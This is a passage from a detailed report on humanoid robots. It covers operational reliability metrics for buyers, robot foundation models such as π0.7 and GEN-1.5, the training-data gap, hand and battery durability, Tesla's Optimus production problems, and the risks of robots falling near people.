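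Suppose one robot moves 60 totes an hour while it is running. It needs three two-minute interventions an hour, so it loses six minutes and moves 54. If it also breaks down after every 100 hours of work and each repair takes eight hours, its average falls to 50. A second robot moves 52 an hour, but needs one two-minute intervention per eight-hour shift and breaks down every 1,000 hours. It averages about 51.

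The second robot looks slower in a video but moves slightly more totes. The bigger difference is that it needs only two minutes of a person's help per shift, while the first robot needs 48. With ten of the first kind, the warehouse would need one person to spend nearly the whole shift rescuing them.

The buyer should ask for at least several months of these figures from a customer's site where the robot does the same job. The figures should cover every robot that has worked there, including any the maker has removed.

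## Whether robots can learn general skills from data

Almost every robot in a factory or warehouse does a job that engineers prepared it for. If a robot could learn a new job from instructions or a few examples, most of that preparation would be unnecessary. The field's main technical disagreement is whether more data will make this possible.

### How engineers build a VLA model

The start-up Physical Intelligence introduced its model π0.7 in April 2026. Its engineers started with Google's Gemma 3, a model that had already learned from pictures and text (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). Gemma 3 has about four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

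The next stage used demonstration data. Each recording contains camera images, the angles of the robot's joints, the commands its motors received and a written description of the task. The model learns to give a high probability to the next 50 commands in the recording (a), given the latest camera images and joint angles (o) and the instruction (C). Formally, training maximizes the average of log π(a | o, C).

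Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so each 50-command sequence covers one second of movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then computes a new sequence from fresh camera images. If it carried out much longer sequences without new images, it would not adjust when an object slipped.

A smaller network with 860 million parameters produces these commands by starting from random numbers and refining them in five steps. Because it starts from random numbers, it can produce one of the motions operators demonstrated instead of an average of them. If half the operators reached around a glass to the left and half to the right, a network that learned the average would drive the hand into the glass.

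A robot trained by imitation also copies its operators' hesitations and mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task itself, and training favours the attempts that went well. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence used this method on real robots to improve an earlier model's success rates and speed. π0.7 then learned from recordings of those robots, including their failures.

To stop the robot from learning bad habits from the failures, people labelled recordings with a quality score from 1 to 5 and marked any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fast time. In a laundry test, Ai and colleagues trained versions of the model, with and without the labels, on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the recordings and on all of them. With labels, the robot kept improving as worse recordings were added, but without them the extra data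 could make it perform worse.

### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, made the best-known estimate of how much data robots lack. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

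Ten thousand robots recording around the clock would collect 10,000 years of data each year and close the gap in ten years, or in thirty if they worked one eight-hour shift a day. Operators would be harder to find than robots. Makers shipped more than 10,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but teleoperating that many around the clock would take some 42,000 people, since a week has 168 hours and an operator works about 40 of them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* that, as Goldberg has pointed out, every eight hours of this tedious work yields only eight more hours of data.

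The estimate assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model and that reading time is a fair way to compare them, but neither assumption is obviously true. At 250 words a minute, a person reads 15,000 words in an hour. A robot receiving 50 commands a second gets 180,000 in that time, but most are nearly identical to the one before. Counting each command as a word makes the robot's hour seem twelve times as informative, though it may contain less that is worth learning. The number of years depends on how fast people read, which has little to do with how much practice a robot needs.

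The requirement could be far smaller, judging by how little experience children need. An eight-year-old who has been awake for 13 hours a day has had about 38,000 hours of experience, or a little over four years, and can make a sandwich. Evolution gave the child a head start that a robot lacks, but a VLA model is built on a model that has already learned from those 100,000 years of text and pictures. It still needs experience of movement and contact.

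In another way, the estimate is too optimistic about robots. Internet text covers almost every subject, while a year of folding towels teaches a robot mostly about towels. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels. That is 22 times as much as the research dataset he used for comparison. The data helped to produce good parcel sorters, which still drop a parcel a few times an hour. It also helped Ambi develop a machine that stacks parcels, but it didn't produce a robot that could do housework.

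The amount of data has also grown quickly. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that the start-up had 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years. By April 2026, it had more than half a million hours, or about 57 years. Measured against 57 years of data instead of one, Goldberg's gap shrinks from 100,000-fold to about 1,750-fold.

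However, Goldberg was counting video combined with robot motion commands. Generalist's hours come from people wearing recording devices, so hardly any of them count by his definition. The gap has shrunk more than fiftyfold or barely at all, depending on how well a person's hand movements can substitute for a robot's.

### Where more data could come from

Teleoperation gives the most exact record, because the robot's own joints measure every movement, but it is slow. Generalist says such recordings are less fluid than ordinary human movement because of the lack of force feedback, the delay between operator and robot, and poor visibility. Lichtenberg reports that humanoid companies are building "robot gyms" to collect data, and that some now give people goggles and gloves to record their movements instead.

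Recording people directly costs less because nobody has to buy or repair a robot. Generalist was collecting over 10,000 hours of data a week by November 2025. At that pace, it would need nearly 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's 100,000 years of data, though the company said collection was speeding up.

Goldberg calculates that YouTube already holds about 35,000 years of video, but he doubts that it will help much. Software cannot yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture, and he expected no solution in the foreseeable future. Some companies are still trying to use such video. Runway, known for generating video, released a robot model called Praxis-1 in autumn 2026 that learns mainly from footage shot from a bystander's viewpoint, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026). If such models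 become reliable at delicate work, Goldberg will have been wrong to doubt the value of this video.

Simulators are faster than any of these methods, but Goldberg considers them unreliable for teaching robots to handle objects. Google DeepMind also uses them to compare versions of a robot model, which needs less accuracy. It ran more than 90 per cent of its test episodes in simulation while developing one model, according to the Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). The simulator ranked the versions in much the same order as tests on real robots did.

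A learned world model, such as Nvidia's Cosmos, predicts what will happen next. The world model used with π0.7 generates an image of how the scene should look when the robot finishes its current step. π0.7 uses this image as a goal, and the world model generates a new one at least every four seconds. In one test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on moving it the other way. Ai and colleagues found that the images were critical to the robot's success.

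This is limited evidence against Yann LeCun's view that predicting pixels is a dead end for robots. A still image of the scene a few seconds ahead is much easier to predict accurately than a long video, and π0.7 still has to generate the movements itself.

Goldberg would rather collect data from robots that are already earning money. He recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering to make a robot reliable enough to sell. The data it collects at work can then be used to train a better model, which can take on a related task. This method has worked for Waymo and Ambi. Its weakness is that commercial robots mostly repeat the same tasks. The Digit robots at GXO, for example, add more hours of data on moving totes.

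### What π0.7 did in unfamiliar places

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They set up 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying objects, opening furniture and cleaning up spills. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than the company's two previous models. Across all the experiments, it often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks it had trained on, and 60 to 80 per cent of the time on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot.

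None of these robots was a humanoid. They had one or two arms on a fixed or wheeled base, and simple jaws for hands. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the same training would work with jointed fingers.

One experiment compared π0.7 with people at folding a shirt using two heavy industrial arms. The company had recorded shirt folding on small, light arms but had never used the heavy ones for laundry. Ten of its best teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with the heavy arms, made three attempts each. They succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for π0.7.

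With only 30 human attempts, chance could easily have shifted the operators' score by 14 percentage points either way. The operators also had no practice, and most people would improve after an afternoon of it. But π0.7 did more than repeat what it had seen. Operators had tilted the gripper on the small arms to pinch the cloth against the table, while the model used the heavy arms to grip the cloth from directly above, which suited those arms better.

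The air-fryer test has attracted the most attention. Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations of cooking with an air fryer. When an engineer just told the robot to load a sweet potato into one, it made a few false starts and did part of the task, according to the company's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". After several of these sessions, the engineers trained another part of the system to give the instructions. The robot could then work alone about as well as it had with a coach, and nobody had needed to steer it.

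The robot's success depended heavily on how the task was worded. In an early version of the experiment, it succeeded 5 per cent of the time. After the team spent about half an hour improving the explanation, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time, one of the researchers said in an article republished by BusinessGhana as *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. An optimist can fairly conclude that the robot already had the necessary skills and only needed better directions, though a customer might notice that the same robot could look useless or nearly perfect depending on who gave them.

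### Results from Google, Figure and others

Google DeepMind has tested a single model on three kinds of robot, including Apptronik's Apollo humanoid. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes 230 tasks that test how models handle changes in the background, the wording of the instructions, the movements required and the task itself. The team ran the competing models in turn on the same robots, so that a change in lighting or a worn gripper would affect all of them. The new model beat its predecessors in every category.

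Apollo also performed tasks for which the training data came only from a different, two-armed robot. Apollo gained the most from data recorded on other robots because the team had few recordings from the humanoid itself. But a method designed to transfer movements between bodies helped Apollo less than it helped the other robots, perhaps because Apollo differs so much from them. Weaker transfer to humanoids is a risk for any company that hopes to train on cheap arms and then sell humanoids.

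The team reports most of its results as progress scores, which give credit for part of a task. A robot that completes three steps out of four and then drops the plate might score 75 per cent. These scores are a sensible way to compare models, but a customer would consider that attempt a failure.

Figure's Helix, a model from February 2025, controls a humanoid's upper body, including its fingers. A large network interprets the scene several times a second, and a small one converts its output into movements 200 times a second. Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of recordings of teleoperated robots and showed two robots putting away groceries they had not handled before. Most of this evidence is video, so it is hard to compare Helix with models whose makers publish success rates.

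Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 model learns new tasks from very little data. A person performs the task once with handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, and the model then attempts it with a robot. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59 per cent of the time, according to the company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. After very brief extra training on five minutes of data for each task, or about 50 demonstrations, it succeeded 83 per cent of the time. The company describes the tasks as simple and the skills learned from a single example as brittle.

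The start-up Skild AI has tried longer tasks with its S1 model, which watches one video and then attempts jobs of up to ten minutes, such as potting a plant or making pancakes. According to NVIDIA, S1 succeeded at about 66 per cent of individual steps in Skild's tests, compared with 9 per cent for a similar system. At that rate, it would complete a five-step job without a mistake only about one time in eight. DataNorth AI's *Skild AI launches S1* points out that Skild has not published the number of trials or the test itself, and that the weaker system was another version of Skild's own model.

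### Scores on public tests

All these companies chose their own tasks and scored their own results. Public tests, in which different developers' models attempt the same tasks, give lower scores. On 1 December 2026, the best model on the main leaderboard of RoboDojo-Sim, a set of simulated tasks, had an average success rate of about 36 per cent, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). The model, from the Chinese company Manifold AI, ranked above models from Nvidia, OpenAI and others.

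An older Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, scores 20.5 per cent on another public benchmark, MolmoSpaces. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that another company, Multiverse Computing, shrank this model by 60 per cent and raised its score to 30.8 per cent. An improvement after such a large cut is odd, and suggests that these scores depend a good deal on how a developer adjusts a model before the test.

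A robot with truly general skills ought to cope with tasks chosen by other people, and the leading models still fail most of the tasks in these tests. The low scores don't prove that the companies exaggerate, though. A model trained on real kitchens may do badly in a simulator because of the reality gap alone, and π0.5 is two versions behind π0.7.

### New skills or new combinations

To load an air fryer, a robot has to open a drawer, pick up a potato, put it down and close the drawer. π0.7 had done each of these steps with other objects. The company also searched its training data and found two recordings of robots closing an air fryer, and some related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues accept that the model may mainly be "remixing" skills it already has, and argue that this is the essence of the generalisation they want.

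For a buyer, a robot that combines familiar skills in new ways may be as useful as one that learns new skills. Much housework consists of opening, grasping, wiping and placing, so a robot that could do these four things reliably in any order would be very useful.

The best candidate for a new skill is GEN-1.5's use of a dustpan. Generalist had shown the model how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. Given a dustpan instead, the robot used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. The company searched written descriptions of nearly 1.9 million recorded scenes and found nothing very similar, though it could have missed a similar movement that was described differently. Even so, the robot had to recognize what the dustpan was for, or at least what its shape allowed.

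Some tasks probably need movements that a robot can't produce by rearranging ones it has already learned. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, gave Understanding AI the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given one with buckles. It is unclear whether today's robots could manage the buckles. In January 2026 Holson published a second list of household challenges, including hammering a nail, making a bed and catching an egg without breaking it. Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them by about September. Catching an egg depends on timing and on giving way at the right moment, and a robot that has only picked up eggs may not have learned either.

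Companies that sell this technology still expect it to need training for each job. Galbot had to train its robot to pick up each new product that arrived at a pharmaceutical warehouse in China, although the company said this took only five minutes. In October 2026, six months after announcing π0.7, Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that developers upload their own recordings and adapt the model to their task. Few customers would need this service if π0.7 could already do whatever they asked.

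### Whether success rises predictably with data

Developers of language models plan their spending with scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data. Generalist reports one for robots:

L(D) = (D꜀ / D)^α

L is the error in the model's predictions of what a demonstrator will do next, D is the amount of general training data, and D꜀ and α are constants that the company measures for each group of tasks. Ten times as much data always divides the error by 10^α. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 21 per cent. Halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data, so progress can be predictable but very expensive.

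The formula also predicts how closely a robot will match a demonstrator's movements, while a customer needs to know whether it will complete the task. A robot can move differently from the demonstrator and still fold the shirt, or copy the demonstrator almost perfectly and miss the sleeve by a few millimetres. Generalist did test its models on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were watching. More general training led to more successes when each version then received the same 5.6 hours of data for the task. But its best models, which succeeded 99 per cent of the time in some cases, had more than 550 hours of data for the task.

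Five months later, Generalist's GEN-1 averaged 99 per cent across three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones) with about one hour of robot data per task. The earlier GEN-0 had averaged 64 per cent on them, and a version with no general training had averaged 19 per cent. The rise from 19 to 64 is good evidence that general data helps, because the company compared versions of the same model. The later rise to 99 is harder to interpret because Generalist had by then collected much more data, improved its algorithms and added reinforcement learning. The company says some other tasks it tried did not reach 99 per cent.

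The quality and variety of data seem to matter more than the amount, as Generalist found. Ai and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its data and another without a randomly chosen fifth. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. This is a problem for Goldberg's estimate, which measures data only in years, and for any company that plans to succeed by recording the same few chores millions of times.

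Generalist announced in 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The warehouse-robot company Dexory told Lichtenberg in November 2026 that the industry still didn't have enough data. Generalist has the largest collection of data and Dexory sells data, so each claim favors the company that made it.

### Results that would change minds

Recent results further weaken the cautious builders' claim that every new task needs a lot of work. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. By April 2026 its π0.7 model could turn a shirt the right way out about as well as a model trained specially for that task. π0.7's training had included the task, but the model needed no further preparation. The sceptics' strongest argument is now that robots are unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. Success rates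 of 60 to 80 per cent are remarkable for research but far too low for paid work.

A sceptic such as Brooks or Hurst should change position if a robot with jointed fingers completed more than 95 per cent of a list of household tasks in unfamiliar homes, over hundreds of attempts and without new demonstrations. Outsiders would need to write the list after the model's training had ended. They should include some tasks that depend on touch or timing, because a robot could pass a test of only picking and placing by recombining skills it had already learned.

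Optimists should change their minds if success on unfamiliar tasks stops rising while the data keeps growing. For example, Generalist's collection might grow from half a million hours of varied data to five million while its robots still failed one unfamiliar task in four. Generalist would then be paying for more practice at familiar work, and LeCun's case for a different kind of model would look much stronger. Collecting the additional data would take more than eight years at 10,000 hours a week, or less than one year at 100,000.

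## Hands, wear and reliability

A robot that has learned a job still has to repeat it hundreds of times a day without dropping things or breaking. Few demonstrations test this, because most last only a few minutes.

### From one success to a full shift

Suppose a job has 20 steps, such as finding a part, closing the fingers on it and turning it the right way up. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, regardless of what happened before, the robot completes the job about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). The table assumes that a robot attempts the job 600 times in an eight-hour shift, or once every 48 seconds, and that a person needs two minutes to clear each failure.

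| Success per step | Success per job | Failures per shift | Help needed per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 109 | 3 hours 38 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | 12 | 24 minutes |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | About 1 | About 2 minutes |

An engineer filming the 99 per cent robot would probably get a good video on the first attempt, and three attempts would produce at least one good video more than 99 per cent of the time. In a factory, the same robot would fail every four or five minutes, and it would spend so long waiting for help that it couldn't fit 600 attempts into the shift.

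A remote operator can clear some failures, for instance by steering the hand back to a part it has missed, but someone on site has to fetch a part that has rolled under the conveyor. If that person normally works at the next station, that station may have to stop too. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, Figure's own staff maintained the robots, but a customer with hundreds of robots would probably need its own employees to do this. One person could look after at most two of the 99 per cent robots, but in principle 20 of the 99.9 per cent robots.

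Real failures are not independent, although this calculation assumes they are. A worn fingertip or a batch of shiny parts can cause a run of failures, so a robot may work perfectly all morning and then need help every few minutes.

A robot can also correct some of its own mistakes. If the 99 per cent robot noticed nine out of ten failed steps and retried each one once, with the same chance of success, its failures would fall from 109 a shift to about 13. That is almost as good as making every step ten times more reliable. Retrying works well when the robot hasn't gripped a box properly, but not when it has dropped a glass.

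Factories can also make the job easier by shortening it and always presenting the parts the same way. That probably helped PIABOT's G2 robot complete 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. But even a robot that never drops a part may have to stop because a component has worn out or broken.

### Why hands are so hard to build

Industrial robots have usually avoided the need for hands by using grippers designed for objects of known shape and size, as Robotics and Automation News' *A look at the key technical hurdles in creating truly functional humanoid* explains. A humanoid hand has to hold many kinds of object, so it needs more joints, each with its own actuator.

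A robot holding a one-kilogram tool between its finger and thumb must press with about 10 newtons at each fingertip to stop the tool from slipping, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.5. A sensible margin raises that to 20 newtons. If the fingertip is 8 centimetres from the knuckle, the knuckle needs a torque of 20 × 0.08, or 1.6 newton-metres. A motor small enough to fit inside the finger might produce only a hundredth of a newton-metre. It would need gears that multiply its torque 160 times, or more to make up for friction in the gears.

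Such gears have small teeth that carry large forces. They also make the finger vulnerable to knocks. When a finger hits a table, the blow has to turn the motor backwards through the gears, and the motor's resistance to this grows with the square of the gear ratio. At 160 to 1, the motor's inertia is effectively 25,600 times larger at the joint. The motor can't turn quickly enough, so the gear teeth take much of the shock.

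Designers can instead put larger motors in the forearm and connect them to the fingers with cables, much as tendons connect our fingers to our forearm muscles. To produce 1.6 newton-metres at a pulley with a one-centimetre radius, the cable has to pull with 160 newtons, about the weight of 16 kilograms. The cable bends every time the finger moves, and it loses force to friction wherever it rubs around a curve. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, a cable that slides around a total of half a turn loses 27 per cent of its pull. The cable also stretches, so the finger no longer moves exactly to the position the software calculated.

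A robot with more joints also has more parts that can fail. Suppose each powered joint runs for an average of 10,000 hours before it fails, and a failure in any joint stops the robot. Hand failures alone would stop a robot with two single-motor grippers every 5,000 hours on average. With two six-motor hands, like those on the Fourier GR-1, it would stop about every 830 hours. With 20 motors in each hand, it would stop every 250 hours, or about every six weeks if it works one shift a day. On these numbers, Agility's choice of claw-like grippers for Digit makes sense if the customer only wants it to move totes.

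Touch sensors are another part that wears out. Many of them measure how far a soft layer bends or compresses, either electrically or with a tiny camera behind a gel. The layer has to be soft to respond to a light touch, but it also rubs against every object the robot picks up. A thicker cover lasts longer but spreads the pressure and absorbs the faint vibrations that show an object is slipping. Lambert reports that Elon Musk described a similar conflict in October 2026, saying that fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and that they can't heal as human skin does.

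Tesla is developing a quickly replaceable "sensing glove" instead of building sensors into the hand, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*. This is a sensible response to wear, since changing a glove should be much easier than rebuilding a finger. But a policy that learned to hold an egg with a new glove could grip too hard or too softly with a worn one, because the same reading may correspond to a different force. Tesla would have to recalibrate the gloves as they age or train the policy on worn ones too. Durable sensors are even more important if, as Brooks argues, robots need touch to become dexterous.

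### Tesla's trouble with Optimus

Tesla's difficulties with hands go back at least to 2025, when it planned to build at least 5,000 Optimus robots. Nearly eight months into the year, it had built only a few hundred, according to Quartz (2025). Heise's *Optimus Bot* reports that Tesla dropped the target and that problems with the hands had forced it to improve the design.

In 2026 Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in Fremont to make room for robots. It reported in its second-quarter update that it had begun construction for Optimus there and expected production later in the year. While Tesla was still fitting out the line, Musk told investors that Optimus would be its hardest product to scale up, because "everything on the robot is new". A car company can order wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but Tesla had to set up a supply chain for Optimus from nothing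 or make the parts itself.

*Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, published by The Information in September 2026, gives the most detailed account of the Optimus production scale-up. Output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, according to a summary of the report in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. But the hands were fragile, parts were misaligned on the assembly line, and suppliers struggled to maintain quality at higher volumes.

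Tesla uses most of these robots itself for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories work under supervision in tightly controlled areas, and Tesla programs them for specific tasks. The version it plans to sell will have to meet stricter standards for durability and reliability than V3, the version it is building now.

The robots also generalised poorly. Tangermann reports that they could take days to learn basic tasks, even though Tesla had hundreds of thousands of hours of training data. Zhou Yong of LinkerBot said a new project may take longer, one or two months, but his figure covers getting a robot working at a customer's site, and a basic task is only a small part of that.

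Tesla confirmed much of this account on 21 October, when it published its third-quarter results. It said production had started at Fremont and the first robots to meet its mass-production standard had come off the line. The company considers its manufacturing process good enough to make commercial robots, although both the process and the design still need work, 易 reports. Tesla published no output figure and left the entry for Optimus's production capacity blank.

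On that day's investor call, an Optimus engineer said the hand was one of the hardest areas, along with custom gears whose reliability was still a concern. Musk, who has changed the delivery date more than once, hoped to solve these problems by the end of 2027, along with others in durability and the AI. He had an obvious reason to tell investors the robot was nearly finished, so these admissions are good evidence that the faults are serious. They also suggest that The Information's unflattering report was broadly right.

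Small risks of failure compound across a robot's parts as they do across the steps of the 20-step job. Musk said there were "10,000 things that have to go right" to produce an Optimus (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). If a robot had 10,000 parts and one part in 10,000 were faulty, about 63 per cent of robots would contain at least one faulty part. Even at one in 100,000, nearly 10 per cent would. Inspectors would catch many of these faults, and some would do no harm, but a car-parts supplier's usual quality may not be good enough for such a complicated machine.

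Poor durability could also hold up Tesla's Optimus Academy, which needs at least 10,000 robots. At 300 a week, Tesla would need about eight months to build them. But if each one wore out after a month and Tesla didn't repair it, the company would never have more than about 1,300 working at once. At 1,000 a week, it would have about 4,300, and each one would have to last at least ten weeks to keep 10,000 practising. Repairs would help, but they would take technicians and spare hands away from the production line.

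Lambert argues that every humanoid company, not just Tesla, is struggling with hands, durability and AI, and that XPeng and Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla. Tesla is also showing signs of progress, with output in August about ten times its second-quarter level. It says it has largely settled the design of most of the electromechanical systems apart from the hand. Musk promised a video within a month or two showing Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. Such a video could be good evidence about the AI, but it couldn't show whether the hands would last.

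### Batteries and heat

Many humanoid prototypes run for only a few hours before they need charging, according to Robotics and Automation News. Digit and Atlas both work for about four hours at a time, but Atlas works for only about two when lifting heavy loads.

Doubling the size of a humanoid robot's battery less than doubles its running time, because the robot has to carry the extra weight. Suppose a robot weighs 66 kilograms, including a 10-kilogram battery that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram. If it uses an average of 500 watts, it can run for four hours. If its power use rises in proportion to its weight, it would need a battery of about 24 kilograms, not 20, to run for eight hours. To run for 16 hours, it would need an 86-kilogram battery, which weighs more than the original robot. The added weight would also wear out the leg joints faster and make a fall more dangerous.

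It is easier to charge the robot during the day or change its battery. If Digit needed an hour to recharge after every four hours of work, it could work for about 19 hours a day. A customer that wanted four robots working around the clock would have to buy five, or six if charging took two hours. Charging is less of a problem on a single shift, because employees take breaks too, and the factory may be able to schedule charging for lunchtime.

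Atlas's three-minute battery swap largely solves the problem of time lost to charging. Even if the robot lifted heavy parts all day and changed batteries every two hours, it would lose only about 2 per cent of its working time. The customer would still have to buy spare batteries and keep them charged. Each robot would need one spare if a battery took as long to charge as to run down, and two if charging took twice as long.

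Batteries also wear out. A robot that works around the clock on four-hour batteries uses six full charges a day. If a battery can take 1,500 charges before losing too much of its capacity, a robot with two batteries would wear both out in about 500 days. Neither charging nor replacing batteries looks like a fundamental obstacle in a factory, which has plenty of electricity and can put a charging station beside the robot.

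Heat can stop a robot even when its battery is full. Doubling a motor's torque roughly doubles the current and produces about four times as much heat in its windings. A motor that can get rid of 50 watts of heat but produces 100 watts while lifting can lift only about half the time, a proportion engineers call its duty cycle. A robot that can lift a heavy part in a video may therefore be unable to do so every minute. Liquid cooling, which Honor used in its half-marathon robot, can raise the duty cycle, but it adds weight and parts that can leak or fail.

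### How long the machine lasts

The International Federation of Robotics assumes that industrial robots last an average of 12 years when it estimates how many are in use. That is 24,000 hours at one shift a day, or about 2,000 hours a year, and 48,000 hours at two shifts. Musk hopes Optimus will last more than a month, which is about 174 hours at one shift a day. He wasn't giving a measured average, but a robot that lasted a month would have less than 1 per cent of an industrial robot's assumed lifetime.

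An industrial arm is easier to make durable than a humanoid. It stands on a solid base, usually has about six joints, and can have gears and bearings as heavy as it needs. A humanoid has to carry its own weight, and its legs hit the ground at every step. At one step a second for half of each shift, it takes 3.6 million steps a year. Robotics and Automation News describes making legs that survive thousands of hours of this as an unsolved engineering problem, particularly when the robot carries heavy objects.

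Small increases in load can greatly shorten a part's life. Under the standard formula for ball bearings, life is inversely proportional to the cube of the load, so a 25 per cent heavier load cuts it roughly in half. Designers can use larger bearings, but these make the leg heavier and increase the load on the joints above. A heavy bearing near the shoulder of a fixed arm is much less of a problem because the robot doesn't have to carry its own base.

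The available records for humanoids cover far fewer hours. Figure's two robots at BMW ran for about 625 hours each over 11 months. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours across all its Digits. That averages 650 hours each if the fleet has had about 100 robots, as the company's accounts loosely suggest, or 1,300 if it has had 50. Some have probably run for much longer, and a low average doesn't mean the others wore out, since many may have spent most of their time unused.

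These records are still an improvement on short demonstrations, and Digit has been doing paid work at GXO for more than two years. But the total hours a robot has worked doesn't show how often it was repaired. An owner might keep a humanoid running for 12 years by replacing every hand and leg several times, as airlines replace aircraft parts. To compare it fairly with an industrial arm, a buyer would need to know which parts the maker had replaced and how often.

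Quick repairs can partly make up for weak parts. If a hand fails every 250 hours and takes eight hours to repair, the robot is available about 97 per cent of the time. If a technician can fit a spare in ten minutes, availability rises to 99.9 per cent. The factory then loses little work, but somebody still has to repair or replace a hand eight times a year for each robot working a single shift a day.

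### The record a factory would want

How reliable a robot has to be depends on how much other work is held up when it stops. A warehouse can send totes to another robot or ask an employee to move them for a while. On an assembly line, one idle station can hold up all the others. A line of 20 robots in a row, with nothing stored between them, will run only 82 per cent of the time if each robot is available 99 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of the time if each is available 99.9 per cent of the time.

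For a job like this, a reasonable minimum standard would be no more than one intervention per shift, at least 1,000 working hours between breakdowns, and repairs that take less than an hour. Counting only breakdowns, each robot would then be available about 99.9 per cent of the time. Two-minute interventions would take up more time in total, but a factory could keep working through each one by holding three finished parts between stations, enough for two minutes and 24 seconds at one part every 48 seconds. A warehouse with spare robots and people nearby could accept more frequent breakdowns.

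If breakdowns happen at random, a fleet has to run for a combined total of about 3,000 hours without one before a buyer can be 95 per cent confident that the robot meets this standard, an average of at least 1,000 hours between breakdowns. Working single shifts, ten robots could do this in about two months, while one robot would need 18 months.

The ten-robot test is much quicker but could miss wear. Each robot would run for only 300 hours, so all ten might pass and then need new fingers at 500. A buyer that expects to use a robot for five years should also look for a few robots that have already worked at least a year at a similar job, and for a list of every part the maker replaced on them. A maker without such a record could guarantee the working hours and pay for the repairs itself. Robots-as-a-Service contracts already move much of this risk to the maker, which still owns the robot.

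## Safety around people

Fences take up floor space and limit the jobs a robot can do. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said that nobody could fill a warehouse with 150 robots if each needed its own plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20. If Diez meant feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

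A fence also removes much of the reason to buy a humanoid. A robot confined to a cell can't walk to its next job, and a customer willing to build a cell could often put a cheaper robot arm in it. Black expects demand to stay modest until humanoids can do several jobs alongside workers. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots: Crossing the chasm from concept to commercial reality* puts working without a fence first in its sequence of problems, ahead of battery life, dexterity and cost.

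### Why cutting the power doesn't make a humanoid safe

An industrial arm has a simple safe state. When someone opens the gate to its cell, a switch cuts power to the motors and brakes hold the joints still. Engineers call an immediate power cut a category 0 stop. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so a category 0 stop can make it fall.

An earlier version of Agility's Digit fell if it lost contact with its external safety controller, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. Agility then installed a separate safety computer inside Digit, which can step in if the main software makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until Digit has stopped without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. But a controlled stop needs working motors and balance software,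 so a broken leg joint could still bring the robot down, and Agility kept its barriers.

A fall can release a lot of energy. For a 73-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, the energy is:

E = mgh = 73 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 640 joules

A 15-kilogram tote would have to drop more than four metres to release as much energy as the falling robot. If the robot falls stiffly, like a 1.8-metre rod pivoting at its feet, its head hits the floor at about 26 kilometres an hour. Such a fall takes roughly 1.3 seconds from a five-degree lean, so a person nearby has little time to notice and step away. A robot that bends its knees as it falls would do less damage.

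Doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy and its centre of mass twice as high, so a fall releases 16 times as much energy. Videos of small robots falling harmlessly are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a full-size robot's fall would be.

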